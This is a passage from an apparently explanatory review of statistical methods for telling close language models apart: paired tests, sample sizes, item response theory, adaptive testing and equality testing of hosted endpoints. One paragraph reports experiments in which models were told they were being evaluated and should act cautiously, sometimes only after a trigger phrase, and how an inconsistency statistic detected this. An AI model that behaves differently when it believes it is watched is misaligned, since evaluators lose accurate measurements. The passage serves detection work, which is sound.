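For pass-or-fail items, *McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, is an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. It uses only the items on which the models disagree, because items that both pass or both fail contribute a difference of zero. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) explains that the disagreements should split evenly if the models are equally good. The tester counts the items that only the first model passes, *b*, and those that only the second passes, *c*, and calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). A result above 3.84, which is 1.96 squared, is significant at the 5% level. In Kotawala's example, the models would disagree on about 339 of the 1,028 items, with only the first passing 195 and only the second passing 144, which gives a result of 7.7.

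The variance *s*² is the share of items on which the models disagree, minus the square of the gap. A tester can therefore plan the evaluation using only the gap and a guess at the disagreement rate, perhaps based on an earlier pair of versions. The table gives the approximate number of items needed for 80% power.

| Items on which the models disagree | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
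| 5% | 150 | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 310 | 1,950 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 620 | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 33% | 1,030 | 6,500 | 25,900 |

The number of questions needed to detect a small gap between two models depends heavily on how often they disagree. Kotawala's data include two examples from the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b were 0.10 points apart and disagreed on just 52 questions, so detecting a gap of that size would take about 34,000 questions. Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B were 0.08 points apart but disagreed on 2,888 questions, so detecting their gap would take about 2.7 million.

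Disagreements can also be too few to test. If two models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and five tosses will all land the same way about 6% of the time. An exact test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, all must favor the same model. Two near-copies that differ on 0.5% of items may not produce six disagreements in a test of 1,000.

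### The resolution ratio

Kotawala applied the sample-size formula to gaps on existing leaderboards. He divided the number of items in each test by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the result the *resolution ratio*. He counted a pair as resolved if its ratio was at least 1.

On an older leaderboard, Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, which made 40 pairs. The eleven unresolved pairs were all seven with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every larger gap was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the top ten were unresolved. He also checked that the sample sizes from the formula give the intended power. He took three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points and repeatedly drew samples of the prescribed size from the real answers. McNemar's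 test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws.

Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equal. A p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to a ratio of about 0.49, and a p-value of about 0.005 to a ratio of 1. But the ratio shows how the number of items in the test compares with the number needed to detect the gap reliably. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gemma-7B passed 295 questions that Llama-3-8B failed and failed 249 that Llama passed. The p-value was 0.049 with the usual approximation and 0.054 with an exact calculation, so the two methods put the result on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. The ratio was about a half, because the test had 10,042 questions and a gap that small takes about 20,000 to detect reliably.

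Two models labeled "unresolved" may still differ, because the standard for resolving a pair is stricter than the label suggests. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs had a p-value of 0.007, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a difference. Uncertainty in the observed gap also makes the ratio uncertain. When Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs on the older leaderboard, three had plausible ratios on both sides of 1. For planning, a tester should put the smallest gap that would matter into the formula, because the observed gap may be due to chance.

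### Replies, questions and training runs

The formulas assume *n* independent observations, and what counts as one observation depends on the claim. If a tester claims only that two models answer eight particular questions differently, each fresh reply is an observation. If the claim is about how the models behave on questions of that kind, each question is an observation, so 1,000 replies to eight questions count as eight observations. Kaplan raises this problem about an eight-question evaluation used in early research on emergent misalignment.

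Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the formula's *s*² into the variance of the models' true differences from question to question and the variance from randomness in individual replies, which is divided by the number of replies per question. If the first part is 1/9 and there is no reply noise, detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, the basis for his advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but his other assumptions then give 1/12, or 727 questions.) With 198 questions and typical reply noise, taking ten replies per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further replies would help much less, because they do not reduce the variation between questions.

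Extra replies to each question help more when the two models are near-copies. If the models have almost the same chance of passing each question, nearly all the noise comes from the randomness of their replies. A model whose chances of passing are spread evenly between 0% and 100% will pass once and fail once on a third of the questions when it answers them twice. For near-copies of such a model, ten replies to each of 2,600 questions would detect a one-point gap about as well as single replies to 26,000 questions. Kaplan's closest comparison, between his 0% and 75% copies with reasoning on, was close to this situation. He attributed 84% of the noise to the models' randomness and the rest to the scorer, with no measurable contribution from differences between questions.

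Miller advises against switching off the randomness so that each model always gives its most likely answer. A model that passes a question 51% of the time would then always pass it, and one that passes it 49% of the time would always fail, so a difference of 2 percentage points would become one of 100. In his example of a true-or-false test, switching off the randomness tripled the variance that remained between questions.

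Questions may not be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of one model's score tripled, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The usual correction multiplies the number of items needed by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *r* is the correlation within groups.

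Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of having few groups, using school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Writing more variants hardly helps, since Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template would cut the standard deviation by about 2%. Kaplan counted question stems rather than paraphrases for the same reason.

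You can't measure how much groups differ from a test with very few of them, so Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs from 12 code repositories, he used the results of three earlier systems to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary if it were tested on 40 tasks from only two repositories. The prediction was within about 13% of the measured value nine times out of ten.

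In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the two models' score differences on each item, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores and the effect cancels. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data, the median correlation of these differences within a subject was only 0.001. But the 14 subjects had about 860 questions each, and with groups that large, even this correlation nearly doubled the number of questions needed. Allowing for it raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The most striking change was for the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart. They needed 13,621 questions instead of 433, because the higher-ranked model's advantage was concentrated in particular subjects.

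Whether four or six is the right count depends on what the leaderboard is supposed to show. If the 14 subjects are a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, an advantage in a few of them is weak evidence of a general advantage. If the claim is only about this fixed mix of subjects, there is no reason to treat them as a random draw. On another set of mathematics problems, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when he fixed the mix. The count also depends on how the questions are grouped. Kotawala found five unresolved pairs after splitting each subject in half and nine after grouping the questions by difficulty.

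For a claim about a training method, each training run is one observation. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two copies of the same network design that differed only in their training seed. For one design, the copies differed significantly in how well they predicted text. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* describes a similar problem in comparing GPTQ and AWQ, two compression methods that use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Drawing a different sample reversed the ranking of the methods in five of eight combinations of model and test. The sample-size formula still applies to claims about training methods, with training runs in place of items and *s* measured across runs.

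### Rare behaviours and small samples

Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, at least in models that a developer is considering releasing. Kaplan notes that published rates of emergent misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. On average, 16 of the first model's replies and 36 of the second's would be misaligned. His own evaluation, which could detect drifts of 3 to 11 points, could not reliably detect a difference this small.

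Close comparisons need many replies because the changes worth catching are so small. To detect a doubling from one reply in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a tester needs about 23,500 independent replies from each model, though items that provoke the behaviour more often would reduce this number. The low rates are not themselves the obstacle, since detecting a gap of half a percentage point between rates near 50% would take even more replies, about 157,000 per model.

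The formulas become unreliable with small samples because they rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known pass rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, were also too narrow.

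The failure is most obvious when pass rates are near 0% or 100%, as they are in many safety evaluations. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, the usual standard error is zero, as if its true refusal rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for single pass rates. Here it runs from 96.3% to 100%, which allows for a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. For paired and clustered comparisons with few questions, they recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a broad range of possible pass rates and narrow it using the data. They acknowledge that the usual formulas are often adequate for larger tests, but argue that the alternatives are nearly as easy to use and no worse there.

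Kotawala's simulations suggest that 500 paired items are usually enough. Five versions of the paired test, including McNemar's, had false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. But for close targets, the number of disagreements is a better guide than the number of items. If two models disagree on 2% of 500 items, only ten items are informative, so an exact test is safer.

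### Many comparisons at once

The more measures a developer uses to compare two versions, the more likely a false alarm becomes. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For forty tests, each result must then exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power takes only 2.11 times as many items for forty tests, and about 1.6 times as many for the seven aspects of alignment in Kaplan's preliminary run. On Kotawala's older leaderboard, the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

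The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. A developer that is screening for problems and will follow up every alarm may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It limits the expected share of reported differences that are false, and therefore misses fewer real ones. A tester who names one measure in advance and bases the decision on it alone does not need to correct for the others.

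Checking the results repeatedly while adding items raises the false-alarm rate in the same way, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. Some tests remain valid no matter when the tester stops. On MMLU-Pro, the one Kotawala tried needed about 2.15 times as many items as a single fixed-size test.

### Showing that a difference is small

Showing that two models are nearly the same requires a different test, called *equivalence testing*. The tester first declares a margin, such as two points either way, and then runs two one-sided tests to rule out a gap beyond either end. The models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none used a margin declared in advance.

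The number of items again depends on how often the models disagree, rather than on how hard the benchmark is. Compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and on 4.8% of those in GPQA, a harder science benchmark. For a margin of two points and a stated power of 80%, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives a minimum of 2,164 questions for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Those figures are too low because they allow for a 20% chance of failure in only one of the two one-sided statistical tests that the comparison must pass. When the true gap is zero, either test can fail, so the power is about 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA. The original figures are right for a developer that only wants to rule out a deterioration, because that takes only one of the two tests.

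These numbers assume that the models are equal on average. If the true gap were one point, showing that it was below two points would take about 8,700 MMLU questions. Many comparisons are therefore likely to be inconclusive. In public results for 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, 71% showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within two points.

Two results can also be detectably different and still equivalent within the declared margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models performed detectably differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the declared margin was ten. How convincing such a finding of equivalence is depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found five of ten pairs of network designs equivalent at one margin and all ten at a margin 50% larger. *Response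 drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified its five-point margin by noting that the gaps that mattered for choosing a model were 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of three and seven points, so that readers who disagreed with the choice could see how much it mattered.

Two models can have the same average score and still behave differently on individual items. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers changed from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. In an alignment evaluation, this pattern could mean that a model has begun to comply with one kind of harmful request while refusing more of another. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* recommends reporting the disagreement rate beside the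 score gap. When replies vary randomly, a tester should compare that rate with how often each model's own answers differ between runs.

Margins in percentage points work badly for rare behaviours. A rise in misaligned replies from 0.4% to 0.9% more than doubles the rate but is well within a two-point margin. Ruling out a half-point rise from 0.4% takes roughly 2,000 independent replies from each model, even if the true rate has not changed.

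## Which items separate close targets

The number of items a comparison needs also depends on which items the tester uses. If two models always refuse a request, repeating it does not help tell them apart. Exam designers have the same problem with questions that every student gets right, and they address it with *item response theory*. The theory describes each test-taker and each item with a few numbers, which are used to predict how likely the test-taker is to pass the item.

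### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version of the theory gives each model an *ability*, θ, and each item a *difficulty*, *b*, and a *discrimination*, *a*. The chance of passing is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. An item's discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability. On a safety test, "ability" means only the tendency to give the answer the test rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. A difficult item on such a test is one where even fairly cautious models comply.

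Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models passed which items. A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the score on the rest of the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for one MMLU question. Other questions had correlations near zero or below it, and on those with negative correlations, models that did better on the rest of the test tended to do worse.

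The *information* in an item is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). It is highest when the model passes half the time and approaches zero when the model almost always passes or almost always fails. The standard error of a model's estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the items.

Suppose two models' abilities differ by 0.2, and every item has a discrimination of 2. If the models pass about half the time, each item's information is 1. After *n* items, the standard error is 1/√*n* for each ability estimate and √2/√*n* for the gap between them. For 80% power at the 5% level, the gap must be 2.8 times its standard error, so the test needs about 390 items per model (2 × (2.8/0.2)²). If the models pass 95% of the time, each item's information falls to 0.19, and the test needs about 2,060 items per model.

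| Discrimination | Typical pass rate | Gap in pass rates | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10 points | 390 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 points | 2,060 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 point | 8,300 |

Near 100%, a given gap in ability produces a much smaller gap in pass rates. Scores also vary less there, but not by enough to compensate, so the gap in ability is harder to detect. This is consistent with the earlier point that a gap of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect near 100%, because that point holds the gap in pass rates fixed, not the gap in ability. Kaplan's control model gave the aligned answer 97% of the time with reasoning on, so his items provided little information about it, and harder items would have provided more.

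Converting scores to abilities does not remove a ceiling. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models passed more than 95% of the 1,000 items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues regard this as extra resolution among the safest models, but their example compares pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% (43 failures and one), which the ordinary scores already separate. For two models with one failure and two failures, the ability scale increases both the gap between them and the uncertainty.

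### Adaptive testing

In *adaptive testing*, a program chooses each item based on the answers so far. It starts with an estimate of average ability, gives the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. A pass usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this method to follow language models during training. They estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. The program gave one model very easy HellaSwag questions early in training and harder ones as the model improved. It also avoided most questions with wrong answer keys, because they tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, while a random one contained 0.75.

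An adaptive test can stop once its estimate is precise enough. In one trial, Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took from about 20 to more than 80 items. This precision is enough to place a model roughly on the leaderboard, but not to separate it from its neighbour. If two models each have a standard error as large as the gap between them, a comparison at the 5% level will detect the gap only about 11% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 16 times as much information.

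Adaptive tests also complicate paired comparisons. Two near-copies receive the same items until their answers first differ, and after that the program may give them different items. A tester can avoid this by letting the program choose items for the old version of a model and then giving the same items to the new version.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to a much larger group of models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 192 chat models, with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. Each model answered each item once, with random word choice switched off, and each benchmark's usual scorer marked the answers.

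They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying traits, or *factors*, that could explain how the eight abilities varied together. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain because some of their statistical criteria favoured two factors.

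Strict models did well on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests, but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. An update that made a model refuse more requests of every kind would raise some scores and lower another, and the average might hardly change. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging all eight benchmarks, the correlation between a random 25-item test and the full ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any method of choosing items.

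To test those methods, the researchers estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models and tried short tests on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. For refusal strictness, a fixed 25-item test estimated the full score with a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. The improvement was smaller for truthfulness (0.041 compared with 0.048) and tiny for contextual harm (0.065 compared with 0.067).

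Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With ten items, their error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18% to 34% lower than that of random tests. With 25 items the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50 items random tests did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on the average of all eight benchmarks (with OR-Bench-Hard reversed), where it took about 55 random items to match 25 adaptive ones and the two methods converged beyond 100 items.

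Spagliardi and colleagues saw a similar convergence on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark with 5,694 items. Six adaptively chosen items ranked models with a correlation of 0.91 to the full ranking, but by about 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. They suggest that the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items, which an adaptive test soon uses up. On HarmBench, random selection did as well from the start. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items gave a correlation of 0.90, while 3,000 adaptively chosen items gave only 0.82.

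These savings apply to a much coarser task than separating near-copies. A typical error of 0.047 is almost five percentage points for a single model, and a test can rank a varied group of models well even if it can't separate any two models next to each other in the ranking. Close comparisons usually take hundreds or thousands of items, and choosing items by their general discrimination had lost most of its advantage by 100 items.

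### Equal scores and different answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that a 40-item test could separate 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The figure is high mostly because the comparisons were easy. A typical pair came from different developers or differed greatly in size, and a difference on any one of eight benchmarks was enough to separate a pair. Of the 41 pairs that the test could not separate, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer.

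Those 41 pairs had similar scores but still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. The compressed models discussed earlier showed the same pattern.

Some of the disagreements between models are noise. When the researchers collected answers from the same model twice, the marks typically differed on 2.8% of items in the Do-Not-Answer benchmark. They differed on 25% of items in TruthfulQA, whose scorer measures similarity to reference answers and applies a cut-off. If the other six benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, two runs of the same model would differ on roughly 320 items. The median pair of models differed on 1,052, well above this rough estimate of noise. But the closest pair differed on only 284, so the two could be the same model listed twice.

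A model's pattern of answers can serve as a *response fingerprint*. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 hosted models, on 500 chosen items each, and matched each set to the earlier answers it most resembled. This identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries, which probably ran the same model. Their answers differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, less than either entry's answers differed from its own earlier ones. A tester can use the same comparison to check whether a hosted model has changed.

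A fingerprint shows that two models differ but not which one behaves better. If each passes 500 items that the other fails, their scores are equal, and the tester has to read those items to find out whether the difference matters.

The pattern of a model's answers can also reveal a change that barely affects its score. In another experiment, the researchers told models in a prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, estimated ability rose by 0.24 to 0.35. But the models passed some hard items while failing easier ones, which didn't fit any single level of ability. A statistic that measures this inconsistency flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction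 covered every item, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69, but the statistic flagged only 35% of runs because the answers mostly looked like those of a stricter model.

### Separating models in general and separating one pair

The two-parameter formula cannot represent two models of equal ability that are good at different things. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes the model with higher ability has the better chance on every item. If two models have equal ability, the formula predicts no difference between them on any item, however high its discrimination. An item with high discrimination separates strong models from weak ones, but two near-copies may not differ in strength.

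Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions from the BBH benchmark. A version of Llama-3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and a version of Phi-3-mini differed by only 14 correct answers, yet on 2,158 questions only one of them was right. McNemar's test statistic for these totals is 0.09, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. But on 250 questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92.0% and the Llama model 56.0%, a gap of about ten standard errors. On questions about geometric shapes, the Llama model led by 55.6% to 21.6%.

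To describe such patterns, Luo and colleagues added a *model–item interaction*, a term that raises or lowers a model's chance of answering particular items correctly from what its ability predicts. In a separate group of 100 models, the interactions improved predictions of withheld answers in all ten trials. The improvement remained after the researchers accounted for each model's performance by task and by correct answer, so the interactions were more than noise.

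An item can also separate two models for an irrelevant reason. Two versions of Mistral 7B, trained on preferences by different methods, scored almost the same on 250 questions about humorous misspellings (109 and 113 correct). But the first did about 30 points better when the right answer was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. This may reflect a bias toward particular letters or positions rather than a difference in understanding the humour. On a multiple-choice alignment test, such items could separate two models with the same values, so a tester should shuffle the options before interpreting the difference.

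### Whether discrimination carries over

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models used to measure them. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much the choice of models matters. They ranked six models by overall performance, collected 20 replies per question from each, and flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.79% of questions with models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.13% with a mixed group. On GPQA, the harder science test, they flagged between 48% and 58% with every group.

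The researchers also picked 100 questions from each benchmark to separate neighbouring models as widely as possible. On GPQA, questions chosen with Qwen3 models separated neighbouring Qwen3 models 2.90 times as widely as the full benchmark did, while questions chosen with the mixed group separated them 1.53 times as widely. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the ratio fell from 1.68 to 1.04, almost no better than the full benchmark. Questions chosen with other models still helped on most benchmarks, but much of the selected questions' apparent value was specific to the models used to choose them.

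Discrimination carries over even less well between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages. Items that were difficult in one language tended to be difficult in another, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5. For discrimination the correlation was only about 0.1, so knowing which items discriminated best in one language helped little in predicting which would do so in another. Poor estimation doesn't fully explain this, because discrimination values from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language.

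Ratings of whole benchmarks have a similar limitation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define a benchmark's *signal* as the largest gap between any two models' scores and its *noise* as the variation in a model's score near the end of training, both relative to the average score. They used existing small models, trained on 25 collections of text, to predict which collection would produce the better large model. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio gave more accurate predictions, with a correlation of 0.79. A selected set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full set and gave better predictions.

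But the signal depends entirely on the two models furthest apart, so a benchmark can have a high ratio and still be unable to separate a close pair. To compare a close pair, a tester should divide the difference between their scores by the variation between repeated runs. Heineman and colleagues' other method of raising the ratio may be more useful. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, which raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming benchmark. A tester with access to these probabilities could detect a shift too small to change any of the answers.

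### Differential item functioning

*Differential item functioning*, a concept from exam design, fits close pairs better than general discrimination does. An item shows it when people from two groups have the same ability but different chances of passing the item. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) lists several established tests for it, including the Mantel–Haenszel test, which checks whether one group passes the item more often than the other among people with similar total scores.

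Exam designers look for items on which groups of similar overall ability perform differently, usually to find unfair questions. A tester comparing two models can use these items to find where the models differ. Suppose an update changes only how a model responds to questions about medication doses. Its overall ability may stay almost the same, and most highly discriminating items will show no change, but results on the dose items will shift.

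The usual tests compare large groups of people, but here the tester has only two models. Repeated replies can take the place of people, since 20 replies from a model to an item give an estimate of its chance of passing that item. The tester should keep the number of passes on each item instead of rounding it to a single pass or fail. In a simulation in *CurveShift* (2026), where the true discrimination was 1.0, the estimate was 0.49 from rounded results and 0.83 from counts. The loss from rounding was worst on hard items, because nearly all of them round to a fail.

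The tester also needs *anchor items*, on which the models should differ only as much as their overall abilities do. Dhar and colleagues used anchors to find questions that became unusually hard or easy in translation. For each language, their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least, and they used these to put the difficulties on the English scale. They then tested each remaining question for a further shift, correcting for the number of tests. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly.

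For two models, the anchors could be items unrelated to the change under study. If the update affected the anchors too, the tester would mistake part of its effect for a general difference in ability. Testing hundreds of items individually takes many replies, so it is often more practical to group items by subject in advance and test each group as a whole.

### Why chosen items need fresh data

The most direct way to find the items that separate two close targets is to compare both targets' results on each item. But many of the items with the largest gaps will rank that high by chance.

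Suppose a pool has 1,000 items, and two nearly identical models each pass half the time on 950 of them. On the other 50, the first model passes 70% of the time and the second 30%. The overall gap is two percentage points, and detecting it takes almost 10,000 replies from each model. If the tester knew which 50 items separate the models, about 20 replies from each model on those items would be enough.

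To find those items, the tester collects ten replies per item from each model and keeps the items that the first model passed at least four more times than the second. On average, about 85 items qualify, of which only 30 really differ. The gap between the models on these 85 items is about 48 points in the replies used to choose them, but it would be about 14 in fresh replies. Even two identical models would produce about 58 qualifying items, with an apparent gap of 45 points that would disappear in fresh replies.

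The same bias inflates estimates of discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves at random, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured them again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When an item happens to divide a small group of models perfectly, the formula fits best with an infinitely steep curve, so the estimate has no upper limit. To prevent this, the researchers used *regularization*, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. The items then kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, at least partly because the first estimates were less exaggerated.

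More models would also help, but few studies have enough. In *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018), a simulation of exams, errors in estimated discrimination were still falling as the number of test-takers rose from 1,000 to 2,000, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192 models. Asking a language model to pick the best items from their text is not dependable. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tried this with 42 models on reading questions, and the models' direct predictions of discrimination did not reliably match the values measured in students.

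The fresh data a tester needs depends on the claim. New replies to the chosen items are enough to show that those items separate two finished models. But to show that the models differ on a kind of question, the tester has to write new questions of that kind, as Kaplan did for self-interest.

In the example with 1,000 items, three fresh replies to each of the 85 chosen items would be enough to detect the 14-point gap. But the screening had already used 10,000 replies from each model, about as many as an ordinary test of the overall gap would need. Choosing items therefore doesn't reduce the number of replies needed for a single comparison, although it helps locate the difference. It does reduce the number if the tester reuses the items, for example to check whether later versions still have the same fault. Because a later version may also differ in new ways, each test should include a random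 sample from the full pool alongside the chosen items.

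## Testing whether a model has changed at all

Every comparison so far has started from a score, so it could detect only changes that the score reflects. A tester can also ask the broader question of whether two models' answers differ in any way, which statisticians call a *two-sample problem*. The tester sends the same prompts to two *endpoints*, the network addresses at which companies serve models, and decides whether both sets of answers came from the same probability distribution. The test may compare two companies that offer the same model, or one company's service in March and in June.

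This doesn't take a right answer or an alignment scorer, but the tester has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### A permutation test, step by step

A *permutation test* shuffles the answers to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose a tester asks two endpoints the same yes-or-no question ten times each. The first returns yes nine times and the second three times, a gap of six. The tester pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and records the gap between the groups. After 999 such shuffles, the tester counts how many produced a gap of six or more in either direction. On average about 20 will, which gives a p-value of (1 + 20) / (1 + 999), or 0.021. The added ones count the original arrangement, so the p-value is never zero.

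Shuffling works because, if the endpoints are identical, every way of dividing the pooled answers between them is equally likely. This property, called *exchangeability*, can fail if the tester queries one endpoint in a quiet hour and the other in a busy one, since server load can affect the answers. Alternating requests between the endpoints is safer. With several prompts, the tester shuffles the answers to each prompt separately.

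For longer answers, the tester replaces the gap with a measure of distance between two sets of texts, and the choice of measure determines what the test can detect. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two wordings of the same medical recommendation should then have nearly identical embeddings. A non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning, and the endpoints' answers may still differ in wording.

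### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took the wording itself as evidence. They compare two answers token by token and count the positions at which the tokens match. The distance between two endpoints is then

(average matches within the first) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between them)

If the endpoints are identical, all three averages have the same expected value and the expected distance is zero. If the endpoints favour different phrasings, two answers from the same endpoint match more often than two answers from different endpoints. Counting partial matches helps because two 50-token answers are rarely identical, so a test that counted only exact matches might find none.

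To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered five open models by compressing them or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text. With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. It was much lower for the mildest change, storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code for 42 steps. The test detected this change more than half the time, even though the task was to continue Wikipedia passages, which had nothing to do with code.

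An audit in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. A company could reasonably run a model at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and checking each one cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But distance was an imperfect guide to quality, accounting for only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints on a programming test.

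### Log-probability tracking

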